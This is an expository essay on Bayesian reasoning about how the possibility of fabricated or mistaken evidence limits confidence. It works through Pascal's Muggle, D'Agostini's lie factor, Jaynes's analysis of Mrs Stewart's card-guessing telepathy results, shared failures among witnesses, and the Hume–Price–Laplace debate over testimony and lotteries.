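# How the possibility of fabricated evidence limits rational confidence

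## The argument and the ideas it needs

Almost any evidence for a claim could have arisen even if the claim were false. Witnesses lie, people stage photographs, instruments fail, and people occasionally see things that aren't there. A rational agent has to allow for these possibilities, which limits how far evidence can change her confidence. The size of this limit is a question in epistemology, the study of knowledge and rational belief, and chiefly in its Bayesian branch, which treats belief as a matter of degree and uses the probability calculus to work out how the degrees should change. The limit makes no practical difference for most claims, but it matters for those that start out extremely improbable. The usual examples are claims that one person can decide the fate of an enormous number of others.

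Suppose a stranger stops a man in an alley and offers, for five dollars, to use powers from outside this universe to save a vast number of lives. The man declines. Then a gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky, and people in the next street start screaming, so apparently they see it too. Should the man now believe the stranger? Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and decision theory, posed the problem of such offers in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) and left it open. *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) adds the miracle and sets the number of lives at a googolplex, which is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. The man in its dialogue replies that he can believe the stranger has extraordinary powers, but that no experience could ever persuade him that a googolplex of people depend on his five dollars.

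### Credence, odds and bits

A credence is the probability that an agent gives to a claim. Her credence before she takes a piece of evidence into account is the prior, and her credence afterwards is the posterior. The bookkeeping is easiest in odds, the ratio of the probability that the claim is true to the probability that it is false. A credence of one half is odds of 1:1, and a credence of one in a million is odds of very nearly 1:1,000,000. Bayes' theorem then becomes a multiplication:

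posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

The Bayes factor is the number of times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

In *A defense of Columbo*, the physicist Giulio D'Agostini (2010) imagines two kinds of box, one holding only white balls and the other holding one white ball and twelve black ones. Someone picks a box and draws a white ball. That was certain with the all-white box and had a 1 in 13 chance with the mixed one, so the Bayes factor in favour of the all-white box is 13. If the two kinds of box seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds are now 13:1, a credence of about 93%. If the all-white box had seemed thirteen times less likely than the mixed one, the same draw brings the odds only to even. If the person puts the ball back, shakes the box and draws white again, the two draws together have a Bayes factor of 13 × 13 = 169.

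Because the factors of independent pieces of evidence multiply, their logarithms add, and people commonly measure evidence in bits. One bit doubles the odds, ten bits multiply them by about a thousand, and twenty by about a million. A white ball provides only 3.7 bits, but ordinary speech often provides far more. Mark Xu points out that the odds of a given person being named Mark Xu are, generously, one to a million, yet once he has introduced himself, most people would happily bet at 20:1 that his driving licence shows that name. His introduction has shifted the odds by a factor of twenty million, or roughly 24 bits, so a small prior is not a great obstacle in itself.

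D'Agostini then has the agent hear about the ball from a collaborator, who looks at it, throws a die, and reports the wrong colour whenever the die shows a six. With the all-white box, the report "white" has a probability of 5/6. With the mixed box, it can be a true report of the one white ball (1/13 × 5/6) or a false report of a black one (12/13 × 1/6), for a total probability of 17/78. The Bayes factor drops from 13 to about 3.8, mostly because of the false reports. The example can be taken further by replacing the mixed box with an all-black one. Seeing a white ball would then prove that it came from the all-white box, but hearing of one would give a Bayes factor of only 5, because the collaborator still reports a black ball as white one time in six. Unless the collaborator becomes more reliable, the factor cannot exceed 5, whatever mix of balls the boxes contain.

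### Fabrication, error and hallucination

The collaborator with the die lies on purpose, but a colour-blind collaborator who was wrong one time in six would have weakened the evidence just as much. The calculation uses the fabrication probability, φ, which is the probability that this evidence would appear, through fabrication or error, if the claim were false. Bayes' theorem requires only the total. A man who thinks there is one chance in a billion of seeing such a sky because someone has built a projector, and another chance in a billion of seeing it because of a seizure, adds the two to get a φ of two in a billion.

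Deliberate fabrication, honest error and hallucination mislead an agent in different ways. In deliberate fabrication, somebody arranges the evidence so that the claim will look true. In honest error, a witness, an instrument or a record goes wrong without anyone intending it. Hallucination is a fault in the agent's own perception or memory, and there may be no external evidence at all. Hume recognized much of this in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), where he asked whether a man who reports a resurrection "should either deceive or be deceived". In the second part of the same discussion, he asked separately for witnesses with enough good sense to be free of delusion and enough integrity to be free of deceit.

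In *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook on probability, the physicist E. T. Jaynes (2003) discusses a published experiment in which a Mrs Gloria Stewart tried to guess cards by telepathy. By chance alone, she would be right one time in five. Over 37,100 trials, her expected score was therefore 7,420, with a standard deviation of 77. Her reported score was 9,410, nearly 26 standard deviations higher. If chance and telepathy were the only possible explanations, and the prior probability of telepathy were not especially low, its posterior probability would begin with more than a hundred nines after the decimal point.

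Jaynes does not believe it, because luck and telepathy are not the only possible explanations. The record-keepers may have made mistakes. Mrs Stewart may have used a small mirror to trick the researchers. The researchers may have left out her bad days, or made up the whole thing. He calls all of these "deception", whether accidental or deliberate. The difference doesn't matter for his purpose, because any of them could produce the reported score about as easily as real telepathy could. He also thinks each is more likely than telepathy to begin with, so the report can never convince him of telepathy. The harder the score would be to get by luck, the more confident he can even become that somebody made a mistake or cheated.

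The distinction does matter when estimating φ. Honest errors aren't directed at any particular result, so a faulty camera is far more likely to produce a grey smear than a sharp picture of a stranger at a console in the sky. The more specific the evidence, the less likely a mistake is to produce exactly that evidence. Specific detail gives little protection against forgers, who can supply whatever detail will persuade. More witnesses help guard against one person's bad eyesight but help much less against a hallucination, since someone disordered enough to hallucinate a burning sky could presumably hallucinate the screams from the next street as well. That last case is a shared failure, in which one hidden fault affects many pieces of evidence at once, so their agreement proves little.

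### The argument in steps

The man in the alley can defend his refusal as follows.

1. Whatever evidence an agent has for a claim, it could have come about through fabrication or error although the claim was false.
2. The probability of this has a floor, a positive value below which it cannot fall however strong the evidence looks.
3. Evidence therefore has a maximum strength: its Bayes factor cannot exceed one divided by the floor.
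4. Some claims about enormous stakes have priors so small that evidence of maximum strength would still leave them very improbable.
5. No agent can therefore become confident in those claims, whatever anyone shows her.

Step 3 follows from step 2 by arithmetic, and step 5 follows from steps 3 and 4 in the same way. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject premise 2 or 4.

Premise 1 is hard to deny, but it does not imply premise 2. Every body of evidence could have *some* positive chance of being false without there being one positive number that all those chances exceed. For example, a series of ever more careful tests could have fabrication probabilities of one in ten, one in a hundred, one in a thousand and so on without end. These probabilities are all positive, but they eventually fall below any positive number we choose. A defender of premise 2 therefore needs a further reason,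 and the natural place to look for one is in the agent, who receives all her evidence through the same limited senses and fallible brain.

The man in *Pascal's Muggle* has a prior of about one in a googolplex for being able to help a googolplex of people. He would need on the order of a googol (10¹⁰⁰) bits of evidence, and no human sensory experience contains that many. Nor could anyone give him evidence that favoured the claim by a googolplex to one, because the chance that his neurons are randomly "rearranging themselves to fake the same evidence" is tiny but still greater than one in a googolplex. Evidence can overcome less extreme priors. If he is told that a coin will land in one particular sequence over a hundred flips, which has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, he will believe it after watching the flips. He can do so even though people misread coins far more often than that, because a misreading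 would have to produce that very sequence to mislead him. Any floor on the priors that evidence can overcome must therefore lie well below the everyday rate of mistakes.

Premise 4 depends on where the small prior comes from. The man gets his from Robin Hanson's leverage penalty, a rule that makes a claim less probable in proportion to the number of people whose fate it says one controls. Without such a rule, he might have started from a prior that the sight of a burning sky could overcome. Yudkowsky calls an agent in this predicament "Pascal's Muggle", and he means the dialogue to make the predicament look bad. The man admits that odds of one to a googolplex work in practice much like a probability of zero. Jaynes would consider this a serious fault. In *Queer uses for probability theory* (2003), the chapter that contains the case of Mrs Stewart, he rejects a prior of zero for extrasensory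 perception as "too dogmatic", because no amount of evidence could then change the reasoner's mind.

### Older versions

*Pascal's Muggle* uses neurons to state the argument unusually explicitly, but much of the reasoning is older. In the same discussion of miracles, Hume says that testimony establishes a miracle only if its falsehood "would be more miraculous" than the event it reports. This maxim compares two improbabilities without setting a minimum probability for either, and it allows, at least in principle, for testimony good enough to establish a miracle. How good Hume's own argument is remains "highly controversial" (Millican 2025, *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*). Jaynes also found a precursor in Laplace, who observed in the 1810s that people who report miracles weaken the belief they hope to inspire, because their reports make it very probable that they are mistaken or lying.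 Jaynes's treatment of Mrs Stewart goes back at least to June 1994, when it appeared in the contents list of a draft of his *Probability Theory*.

Jaynes comes close to the five-step argument, but his remark about never being convinced concerns only one *kind* of experiment. He thinks advocates of telepathy could still convince their readers if they learned how to make deception seem less probable than telepathy. He had faced similar doubts himself. When he and a colleague announced a method of signal analysis that improved resolution by orders of magnitude, people at first took them for charlatans. People stopped doubting them only after the two handed out free programs that let anyone check the claim on data they chose themselves.

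D'Agostini presented this cap three years before *Pascal's Muggle*, without mentioning muggers. He defines a lie factor, λ, as the probability that a witness reports an event if it did not happen, divided by the probability that the witness reports it if it did. He shows that a report's Bayes factor can never exceed 1/λ, however conclusive the event would have been to someone who saw it. The same formula covers mistaken witnesses and "fabricated evidence". He guesses that, for humans, λ is in practice no lower than about one in a million, but says he has no strong opinion on the exact value.

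D'Agostini's cap falls short of premise 2, however, because it applies to one report at a time. Ten independent reports worth a factor of ten each are barely affected by it, and together they can reach a factor of about ten billion, far more than he would allow any single witness. Capping the whole body of evidence requires a failure that could corrupt all the reports together, such as Yudkowsky's misfiring neurons or a conspiracy among the witnesses.

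### Doubt, strength and priors

How much doubt must remain after strong evidence is a different question from how strong evidence can be, and from how small a prior may rationally be. Suppose, for illustration, that the fabrication probability for a certain claim cannot fall below one in a billion, so that no evidence for it has a Bayes factor above a billion. An agent who starts at even odds and receives the best possible evidence ends with a doubt of about one in a billion. "I might be hallucinating" is then true but has almost no consequences. If she starts at one in a million, the same evidence leaves her at a thousand to one in favour, which is still confidence by any ordinary standard. If she starts at one in 10²⁰, it leaves her at one in 10¹¹, and she should go on disbelieving the claim. The maximum strength of the evidence is the same in all three cases, so the differences in remaining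 doubt are due to the prior.

People also wrongly infer the size of the prior from the doubt that remains. They reason that since they can be wrong about anything, they should give no claim a credence below one in a billion, in which case premise 4 is never true. Yudkowsky's stranger tries a version of this argument and is told that there are too many claims for it to work. A hundred coin flips have more than 10³⁰ possible sequences, only one of which can occur. If each sequence had a probability of one in a billion, the total would be more than 10²¹, but it has to be 1. A subtler argument for a lower limit on priors may survive this reply, but human fallibility alone does not justify one.

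Jaynes measures his belief in extrasensory perception, which is too weak to judge by feel, with a device from the statistician I. J. Good. He imagines that the claim and one rival are the only possibilities, and asks how much evidence would leave him thoroughly perplexed about which is true. His answer corresponds to a prior of about one in ten billion, which about 33 bits of evidence would bring to even odds. Mrs Stewart's reported score is worth several hundred bits against pure chance. Without lowering his prior, Jaynes remains unconvinced by the score, because chance is not the only other possible explanation for it.

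## How the chance of fabrication caps the weight of evidence

The cap follows from the two probabilities that a Bayes factor compares. The probability of the evidence if the claim is true is never more than 1. Its probability if the claim is false is never less than the fabrication probability φ, because fabrication and error are among the ways in which the evidence could turn up without the claim being true. (Sheer luck is another, and it only makes this second probability larger.) It follows that

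Bayes factor ≤ 1/φ

Suppose φ is one in a million, so the evidence can multiply the odds by at most a million. An agent who starts with a credence of 1%, or odds of 1:99, can reach odds of about 10,100:1, a credence of 99.99%. If she starts at one in a million, she can reach at most even odds. If she starts at one in a trillion, she can reach at most one in a million and should still be almost certain that the claim is false.

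The limit on confidence therefore depends on how the prior compares with φ. When the prior is much larger than φ, the best evidence leaves a doubt of about φ divided by the prior, which in the example is 10⁻⁶/10⁻², or one in ten thousand. When the prior is much smaller than φ, the posterior is at most about the prior divided by φ. When the two are roughly equal, the agent ends up undecided, because the claim and its rival explanation started out about equally probable and account for the evidence equally well.

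In medical screening, a positive result can leave the diagnosis undecided. D'Agostini imagines an HIV test that gives a false positive for 0.2% of healthy people and almost never misses an infection. He applies it to a randomly chosen Italian, whose prior probability of infection he puts at 1 in 400. A positive result has a Bayes factor of about 500, but the prior odds were 1:399, so the posterior odds are only about 5:4, a credence of 56% that the person is infected. The result is this uncertain because φ, here the false positive rate of 0.2%, is close to the prior of 0.25%, and the patient learns little beyond her need for another test.

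A φ as small as the prior is therefore not enough for confidence. To raise her probability for a claim from one in a million to 99%, an agent needs evidence with a φ of about one in a hundred million or less. This assumes the evidence was certain to appear if the claim is true. If a true claim would produce it only one time in ten, the limit on its weight falls to a tenth of 1/φ, and φ must be ten times smaller to give the same confidence.

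Uncertainty about φ also weakens the evidence. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that a laboratory is well run, in which case it would report a false result of this kind one time in a billion. She thinks there is a 1% chance that it is careless, in which case it would do so one time in a thousand. Her overall φ is the average of these two rates, weighted by her credences, or about one in a hundred thousand. This is ten thousand times her best guess, and almost all of it comes from the small chance that the laboratory is careless.

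### Reports and the lie factor

People get most of their evidence secondhand, and D'Agostini's version of the cap applies to this case. Let *h* be the probability that some event happened if the claim is true, and *n* the probability that it happened if the claim is false. An agent who sees the event for herself has a Bayes factor of *h*/*n*. An agent who only hears of it has to allow for two routes to the report. Either the event happened and the witness truthfully reported it, or it did not happen and the witness reported it anyway. Adding the two routes for a true claim, doing the same for a false one, and dividing throughout by the probability of a truthful report gives

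Bayes factor of the report = [*h* + λ(1 − *h*)] / [*n* + λ(1 − *n*)]

where λ is the lie factor. For the collaborator with the die, λ is (1/6)/(5/6), or 1/5. With *h* = 1 and *n* = 1/13 the formula gives 65/17, the 3.8 found earlier. If λ is zero, the report is as good as seeing the event. If λ is 1, the witness is as likely to report the event when it did not happen as when it did, and the Bayes factor is 1, which leaves the odds where they were.

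Now let the underlying evidence become perfect, so that the event could not possibly have happened if the claim were false. Then *n* is zero, and the formula reduces to

Bayes factor of the report = *h*/λ + 1 − *h*

This is a weighted average of 1/λ and 1, with weights *h* and 1 − *h*, so for any witness better than useless it cannot exceed 1/λ. It reaches 1/λ only when the event was certain given the claim. (D'Agostini also prints *h*/λ as an upper limit, which leaves out the small term 1 − *h*. The outer limit of 1/λ is correct.)

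The lie factor can give a tighter limit than φ does. Consider a recluse who would invent a certain story one time in a billion, but who would come forward with it only one time in a thousand if it were true. The fabrication probability of about one in a billion would alone allow a Bayes factor of a billion, but the lie factor is one in a million, so the Bayes factor of his story is at most a million. The limit is tighter because his reluctance to speak makes true reports rare as well as false ones.

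D'Agostini tabulates what happens to an event that would favour the claim by a million to one if the agent saw it herself. Converted from his logarithms and rounded, some of the results are:

| Lie factor λ | Bayes factor of the report, if a true claim makes the event nearly certain | Bayes factor of the report, if a true claim gives the event a chance of about 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 990,000 | 91,000 |
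| 10⁻⁶ | 500,000 | 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 9,900 | 11 |
| 10⁻² | 100 | 1.1 |

The right-hand column concerns events that would be surprising even if the claim were true. An eyewitness would still get a factor of a million from such an event, because it would be a million times rarer if the claim were false. But with a lie factor of one in ten thousand, which is very good for a human witness, a listener gets a factor of only 11 from the report. The event is so rare that the chance of a false report is no longer negligible compared with the chance of a true one. Evidence that is conclusive for the person who has it may thus be nearly worthless to everyone she tells, even if no one is making a mistake.

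### Independent and shared failures

More witnesses can overcome this limit if they fail independently. Two philosophers, Bovens and Hartmann, in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, model sources that are better than coin-tossers but not fully reliable. Each source responds only to the fact it reports on, so that once the fact is fixed, one source's report makes no difference to the probability of another's. When *n* equally reliable sources of this kind all report the same thing, their formula gives

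posterior = prior / [prior + (1 − prior) × λⁿ]

The lie factors multiply. One witness with a lie factor of 1/10 is weak evidence, but six raise a prior of one in a million to even odds, eight raise it to 99%, and twelve leave about a one-in-a-million chance that the claim is false. Even a prior of one in a trillion needs fourteen witnesses to reach 99%. Enough witnesses can bring confidence as close to certainty as we like, because λⁿ approaches zero as n grows.

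This is why ten modest reports can outweigh one spectacular one. With a lie factor of 1/100, an event that gives an eyewitness a likelihood ratio of ten billion gives a listener a ratio of at most 100. Ten independent reports of events that each have a likelihood ratio of ten, and that are certain to happen if the claim is true, together give the listener a ratio of about four billion.

All this breaks down if one cause can corrupt every report. Let *s* be the probability of a shared failure that makes every source affirm the claim, true or false. If the claim is false, all *n* sources will affirm it with probability

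φ = *s* + (1 − *s*) × λⁿ

for sources that always affirm it when it is true. Adding witnesses shrinks the second term and has no effect on *s*. With *s* at one in a million and λ at 1/10, six witnesses together have a Bayes factor of 500,000, twelve have one just short of a million, and a thousand have one that is closer still to a million but never reaches it. For a claim with a prior of one in a trillion, the thousand witnesses leave the agent at about one in a million. She could have had half of that from the first six.

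In a footnote to the HIV example, D'Agostini warns that a second test performed by someone else in another laboratory is independent only if it also uses a different principle of measurement. A second positive result from such a test, with the same error rates, raises the patient's probability of infection from 56% to 99.8%. But if both laboratories use the same type of test and her blood contains a harmless substance that triggers it, the second will get the same false positive as the first. An agent who wants to reduce *s* should therefore look for bodies of evidence that no single fault could corrupt together. If nothing could corrupt both, two bodies of evidence that each have a shared-failure probability of one in a million give a combined probability of one in a trillion.

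### When agreement lowers confidence

Extra witnesses who agree can do harm, though in the cases so far they have been useless at worst. The first example in *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) is a Roman pot dug up in Britain that is equally likely to have come from a British or an Italian workshop. British clay contains a trace element, and a laboratory test for it gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. Each positive result therefore multiplies the odds of British origin by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and ten in a row should bring the credence to 99.98%.

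However, a few manufacturers added large amounts of the element during production. Their pots make up 1% of those found. Half of these are British, and they test positive 90% of the time whether British or not. The credence in British origin peaks at 95.4% after five positive results. It falls to 90% after ten and 62% after twenty, and with more positive results it keeps falling towards its starting value of 50%.

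The reason is that an uncontaminated British pot tests negative fairly often, so it has only a 2.8% chance of ten positives in a row, whereas a contaminated pot has a 35% chance. A long run of positives is therefore good evidence of contamination. The probability of contamination rises from 1% before testing to 6.5% after five positives, 20% after ten and 75% after twenty. Once the pot is probably contaminated, the test results depend very little on where it came from.

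The same calculation applies to an identity parade, in which the police show a witness the suspect among several other people. Gunn and colleagues take their error rates from an experiment with simulated crimes. Witnesses failed to pick the culprit 48% of the time when he was present. When he was absent, 80% of them picked somebody, so an innocent suspect in a line of six has about a 13% chance of being picked. The model also includes a 1% chance that the parade is biased, perhaps because the suspect is conspicuous or the staff steer the witnesses towards him. In a biased parade, each witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, whether or not he is guilty.

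Starting from even odds, and using these rates, the credences after unanimous results are:

| Unanimous results | Pot is British | Suspect is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| 3 | 91.1% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 95.4% | 88.0% |
| 10 | 90.0% | 58.5% |
| 20 | 62.3% | 50.0% |

The prosecution's case is strongest with three unanimous witnesses. Even then, the credence is below 95%, and with thirteen it falls to 52%. Reducing the chance of a biased identity parade to one in ten thousand moves the peak to five witnesses and raises it to 99.7%, but ten unanimous witnesses are still weaker evidence than three.

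Some disagreement among the witnesses would strengthen the case against the suspect. With a 1% chance of bias, the credence in his guilt is 99.6% if six of ten witnesses pick him, compared with 58.5% if all ten do. Four dissenters would be very unusual in a biased parade, so the parade was probably fair, and six identifications in a fair parade are far more than an innocent man would be expected to get.

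Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which the Sanhedrin, a court of 23 judges for ordinary capital cases, had to acquit a defendant whom all the judges found guilty. Using error rates from research on juries and assuming a 1% chance that the proceedings were biased, they calculate that the probability of guilt after a unanimous verdict is only about 59%. The connection is weaker than it looks. The Talmud's stated reason is that the court must postpone sentencing until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence, which is a concern about procedure and not obviously about statistics. The judges would also have discussed the case with each other, so their votes would not have been independent even without bias.

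The figures for the parade depend heavily on assumptions. The 1% rate is assumed rather than measured, although Gunn and colleagues suspect that their rates of 1% and below are too optimistic. A real parade can be slightly unfair rather than fair or grossly biased, and the police may run it badly for some witnesses and properly for others. The general mechanism still holds, because it needs only a failure that produces agreement more reliably than the truth does. If witnesses to a fair parade always recognised the culprit, further identifications would never reduce the credence in his guilt. In that case, if biased parades produced an identification only 90% of the time, a long enough unanimous run would rule out bias, and the credence would approach certainty. It would level off at about 99% only if a biased parade produced an identification every time.

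The pot example also shows what kind of failure can impose a permanent limit. If 80% of contaminated pots were British, the credence would settle at 80% instead of 50%. If the test still worked slightly better than chance on contaminated pots, the credence would dip as contamination became likely and then climb again, eventually approaching certainty, because enough weak results add up to a strong one. For a lasting cap, the failure has to cut the link between the evidence and the truth completely. Merely bad evidence can be made up for in quantity. (Gunn and colleagues find another lasting cap in computer tests for prime numbers, where a memory fault can make every repetition pass.)

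### Mrs Stewart and her experimenter

Jaynes's case against Mrs Stewart's telepathy has the same form as the pot example, with deception in place of contamination. Her reported 9,410 hits in 37,100 guesses are 25.8 standard deviations above what luck would give, as he calculated. A post on the forum LessWrong, *miracles and why not to believe them*, gives his probability of getting exactly this score by luck as 3.15 × 10⁻¹³⁹. Recalculation gives about 2.0 × 10⁻¹³⁹, because he rounds her success rate to 0.2536. Someone who could guess right at that rate would get exactly 9,410 hits about one time in 210, so the score favours telepathy over luck by roughly 10¹³⁶ to one.

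In *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, Jaynes adds that the usual bell-curve approximation would have exaggerated this by more than eight orders of magnitude, because it is unreliable so far from the average. The correction makes no difference to anyone's beliefs, because luck is too unlikely an explanation either way, which leaves telepathy and deception.

Jaynes's prior for telepathy is about one in ten billion. He gives no figure for deception, in which he includes honest mistakes, so suppose an agent puts it at one in a thousand. Jaynes assumes that deception could produce the reported score about as easily as telepathy could. The score therefore raises both credences by about the same factor, and deception stays about ten million times more probable than telepathy. The agent ends up almost certain of deception, with a credence in telepathy of about one in ten million.

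Jaynes writes that such evidence has "the opposite effect" from the one its advocates want. This is true of the agent's view of the researchers, but it needn't be true of her view of telepathy, which in the example has become a thousand times more credible. That factor can't exceed a thousand, which is one divided by the prior probability of deception, no matter how long the run of cards is.

Most of the run was unnecessary. At Mrs Stewart's average success rate, deception would have become as probable an explanation as luck after about 800 guesses. If deception had been impossible, telepathy would have become as probable as luck after about 2,700. The other 34,000 guesses only made luck less and less plausible.

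To convince a sceptic, the researchers would have had to reduce the prior probability of deception. Jaynes requires the *total*, across every mechanism, to fall below the prior probability of telepathy, and he thinks there may be a hundred mechanisms worth considering. Precautions against only some of them therefore help little. If the hundred were equally probable and the researchers ruled out ninety, the total would fall only by a factor of ten, and the agent's credence in telepathy would rise from one in ten million to one in a million.

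The calculation assumes that deception explains the score as well as telepathy does. Neither hypothesis predicts exactly 9,410 hits. A cheat could have reported any number, and nothing in the idea of telepathy implies a success rate of 25.36%, which Jaynes chose to fit the data. A fair comparison would spread the probability under each hypothesis over many possible scores, and it is not clear that telepathy would gain from this. Jaynes also admits that his model treats the guesses as independent, and says that allowing for correlations would change the numbers but not the general conclusion.

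None of this proves that telepathy is unreal. Jaynes concludes only that people can tell the truth and still be disbelieved by others who are reasoning correctly. His example is meteorites, which educated people in Laplace's youth dismissed as folklore. They changed their minds after stones fell at Laigle in 1803 and left fragments that Jean-Baptiste Biot and other French scientists could study. Country people had been right all along, but they could have made up their stories, and that would not explain the fragments.

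The Stewart data went the other way. They came from a 1954 book by S. G. Soal, a British mathematician who studied psychical phenomena, and his colleague F. Bateman. Between 1936 and 1941 Soal had run more than 120,000 card-guessing trials on 160 people and found nothing. He then searched his records for guesses that matched the card before or after the intended one, and chose two people for further study, Mrs Stewart and the photographer Basil Shackleton. Twenty-one observers took turns watching the Shackleton experiments. They said they were satisfied with the conditions and could think of no normal way to get the results. Many academics, including the philosopher C. D. Broad, took the work seriously.

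In 1978 Betty Markwick reported that Soal had not chosen the target cards by the random method he claimed. He appeared to have reused earlier sequences of target numbers with extra digits inserted, and a suspicious share of the hits fell on those digits. Later assessments called the evidence of fraud virtually conclusive for two of Shackleton's forty sessions and suggestive for six more. This evidence concerns Shackleton's score sheets, not Mrs Stewart's, so it does not directly show that her 9,410 hits were false. But her results also depended on Soal's honesty, and proven manipulation in one series makes manipulation in the other much more probable.

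The twenty-one observers offered some protection against whispering, hidden mirrors and other tricks that a watchful person might catch. But they offered hardly more protection than one observer would have against an experimenter who doctored the lists and score sheets.

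## Why improbable facts can still be established by testimony

A newspaper that prints the wrong number one time in a thousand reports that ticket 482,917 has won a lottery with a million tickets. Before the draw, this ticket had one chance in a million of winning, so a misprint was a thousand times more probable than this result. Readers are still right to believe the report.

This would be impossible under a crude version of the fabrication floor, which takes the general rate of lies and errors as the smallest possible value of φ. If φ were at least one in a thousand, no report in this newspaper could have a Bayes factor above 1,000, and a reader who started at one in a million would end at only about one in a thousand. She would be just as sceptical of any other number the paper reported, so she could never learn the result of a large lottery from a newspaper.

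### Why the error rate is not φ

The crude floor fails because φ is the probability of this particular evidence. If some other ticket won, the newspaper prints 482,917 only if it makes an error, which it does one time in a thousand, and the error produces that number rather than one of the 999,998 other wrong numbers. If all the wrong numbers are equally likely, φ is 1/1,000 × 1/999,999, or about one in a billion. If ticket 482,917 did win, the newspaper prints its number with probability 0.999. The Bayes factor is therefore about 999 million, or 30 bits, which turns prior odds of 1:999,999 into posterior odds of 999:1. The reader's credence is then 99.9%, the same as the newspaper's accuracy.

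The size of the lottery makes no difference. With *N* tickets and an error rate of *e*,

posterior odds = [1/*N* × (1 − *e*)] / [(*N* − 1)/*N* × *e* × 1/(*N* − 1)] = (1 − *e*)/*e*

In a lottery with a billion tickets, each result is a thousand times less probable than in one with a million, but a mistaken report could also name a thousand times as many wrong numbers, so the two changes cancel.

Real misprints favour some numbers, since a typesetter is more likely to get one digit wrong than all six. Only 54 numbers differ from 482,917 in exactly one digit, so fewer winning numbers are likely to be misprinted as 482,917, but each of them would be misprinted that way more often. These effects cancel, and φ is still about one in a billion, as long as every ticket had the same chance of winning and no number attracts more than its share of misprints. If the report is wrong, the winning number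 was probably one of those 54.

An error that favours one number is more serious. Suppose one misprint in ten comes from leaving last week's number on the page. If today's report repeats that number, φ is about one in ten thousand, and the reader's credence should be only about 1%, even though it was as likely to win as any other number.

Because of the newspaper's error rate, one report can make the reader at most 99.9% confident. If a second newspaper with the same error rate independently prints 482,917, the number can be wrong only if both papers separately printed the same wrong number, so the odds that it is correct rise to about a trillion to one.

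### Hume's maxim and Price's lottery

The lottery example comes from an eighteenth-century dispute about miracles. In *Of Miracles*, the section of the *Enquiry* containing his maxim, Hume held that testimony loses force as the reported event becomes more unusual. He cited a Roman saying, "I would not believe such a story even if Cato told it to me." A strict reader could conclude from the maxim that the newspaper report does not establish which ticket won, because a misprint is less miraculous than a win by that one ticket in a million.

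Richard Price, who had tried in 1764 to improve a calculation in Thomas Bayes's essay on probability, answered Hume in the last of his *Four Dissertations* (1767). *The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013) presents this dissertation as a direct probabilistic challenge to Hume. John Earman's *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000) reprints it with later calculations by Laplace and Charles Babbage.

Price points out that people constantly accept facts that were very improbable before anyone reported them. If the 50,000 tickets of a lottery are drawn one after another, the number of possible orders has more than 213,000 digits, yet ordinary testimony is enough to convince us that they came out in a particular order. He also imagines a newspaper that is right two times in three and mostly reports uncommon facts, such as triplets, deaths by lightning and people in their hundredth year. Readers who rejected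 nine such reports because each event was rarer than a false report would, on average, reject six true ones.

Price concludes that if a witness has no motive to lie, his report is as credible as he is reliable, however improbable the reported event was. One of Price's own examples shows that this goes too far. Someone in the dark takes a ball from a heap of 100 black and white balls, and a witness who is wrong one time in ten reports that it is black. Price thinks the odds are 9:1 in favour of a black ball whether the heap contains 33 black balls, ten or only one. If the witness mistakes each colour for the other one time in ten, the correct credences that the ball is black are 82%, 50% and 8%. They fall because every mistake about a white ball produces the report "black", and the heap contains more white balls in each case.

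### Laplace's two urns

Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, translated 1902), worked out when Price's rule holds. He supposed a witness who lies one time in ten. In one case, someone draws one of 1,000 numbers from an urn, and the witness announces that it was 79. The probability that 79 was drawn and the witness truthfully reports it is 1/1,000 × 9/10, or 9 in 10,000. The probability that another number was drawn and the witness lies by choosing 79 is 999/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/999, or 1 in 10,000. The credence that 79 was drawn is therefore 90%, as Price's rule predicts.

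In the other case, the urn contains 999 black balls and one white one, and the witness announces the white ball. A true report again has a probability of 9 in 10,000. A false one now has a probability of 999 in 10,000, because a witness who lies about a black ball can only say "white". The credence that the white ball was drawn is therefore 9/1,008, slightly under 1%.

The same calculation for urns of other sizes gives:

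| Balls or numbers in the urn | Credence when the witness names a number | Credence when the witness reports the only white ball |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 90% | 0.0009% |

The prior is the same in both columns. As it shrinks, φ shrinks too if the witness names a number, but stays at one in ten if the witness names a colour.

Miracles look more like the white ball. A lottery result is improbable because there are so many other possible results, and a mistaken report could name any of them. A resurrection is improbable because dead people stay dead, but a liar does not have billions of other stories to choose from just because billions of people have stayed dead. Earman thinks the comparison depends on the details of each case, and he is right that some reports of miracles contain many details that a liar could have chosen differently.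 But these details make a report more credible only to the extent that a liar would have had no reason to prefer them.

Laplace also considers whether ordinary reports can together establish an extraordinary story. One witness saw a man dead a fortnight ago, and another saw him alive yesterday. Neither sight is remarkable on its own. Laplace compares the case to two urns, one holding a million white balls and the other a million black ones. Someone moves a ball from one urn to the other, then draws a ball from the urn that received it. One witness says that the first ball was white, and another says that the second was. Each witness is right nine times in ten, and each report on its own deserves a credence of 90%. Together, the reports imply that a single white ball was put in with a million black ones and then drawn out again. The credence that both witnesses are right is about one in 222,000.

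### Babbage's witnesses

Agreement between independent witnesses can overcome a small prior, and it is stronger evidence when there are more wrong answers they could have given. In another of Laplace's examples, two witnesses with accuracies of 9/10 and 7/10 both report that number 2 was drawn from an urn of 100 numbers. If both were lying without colluding, they would have had to choose the same wrong number by chance, which is unlikely, so the credence in number 2 is 2,079/2,080. If the urn held only two numbers, two liars would have to name the same one, and the credence would be 21/22.

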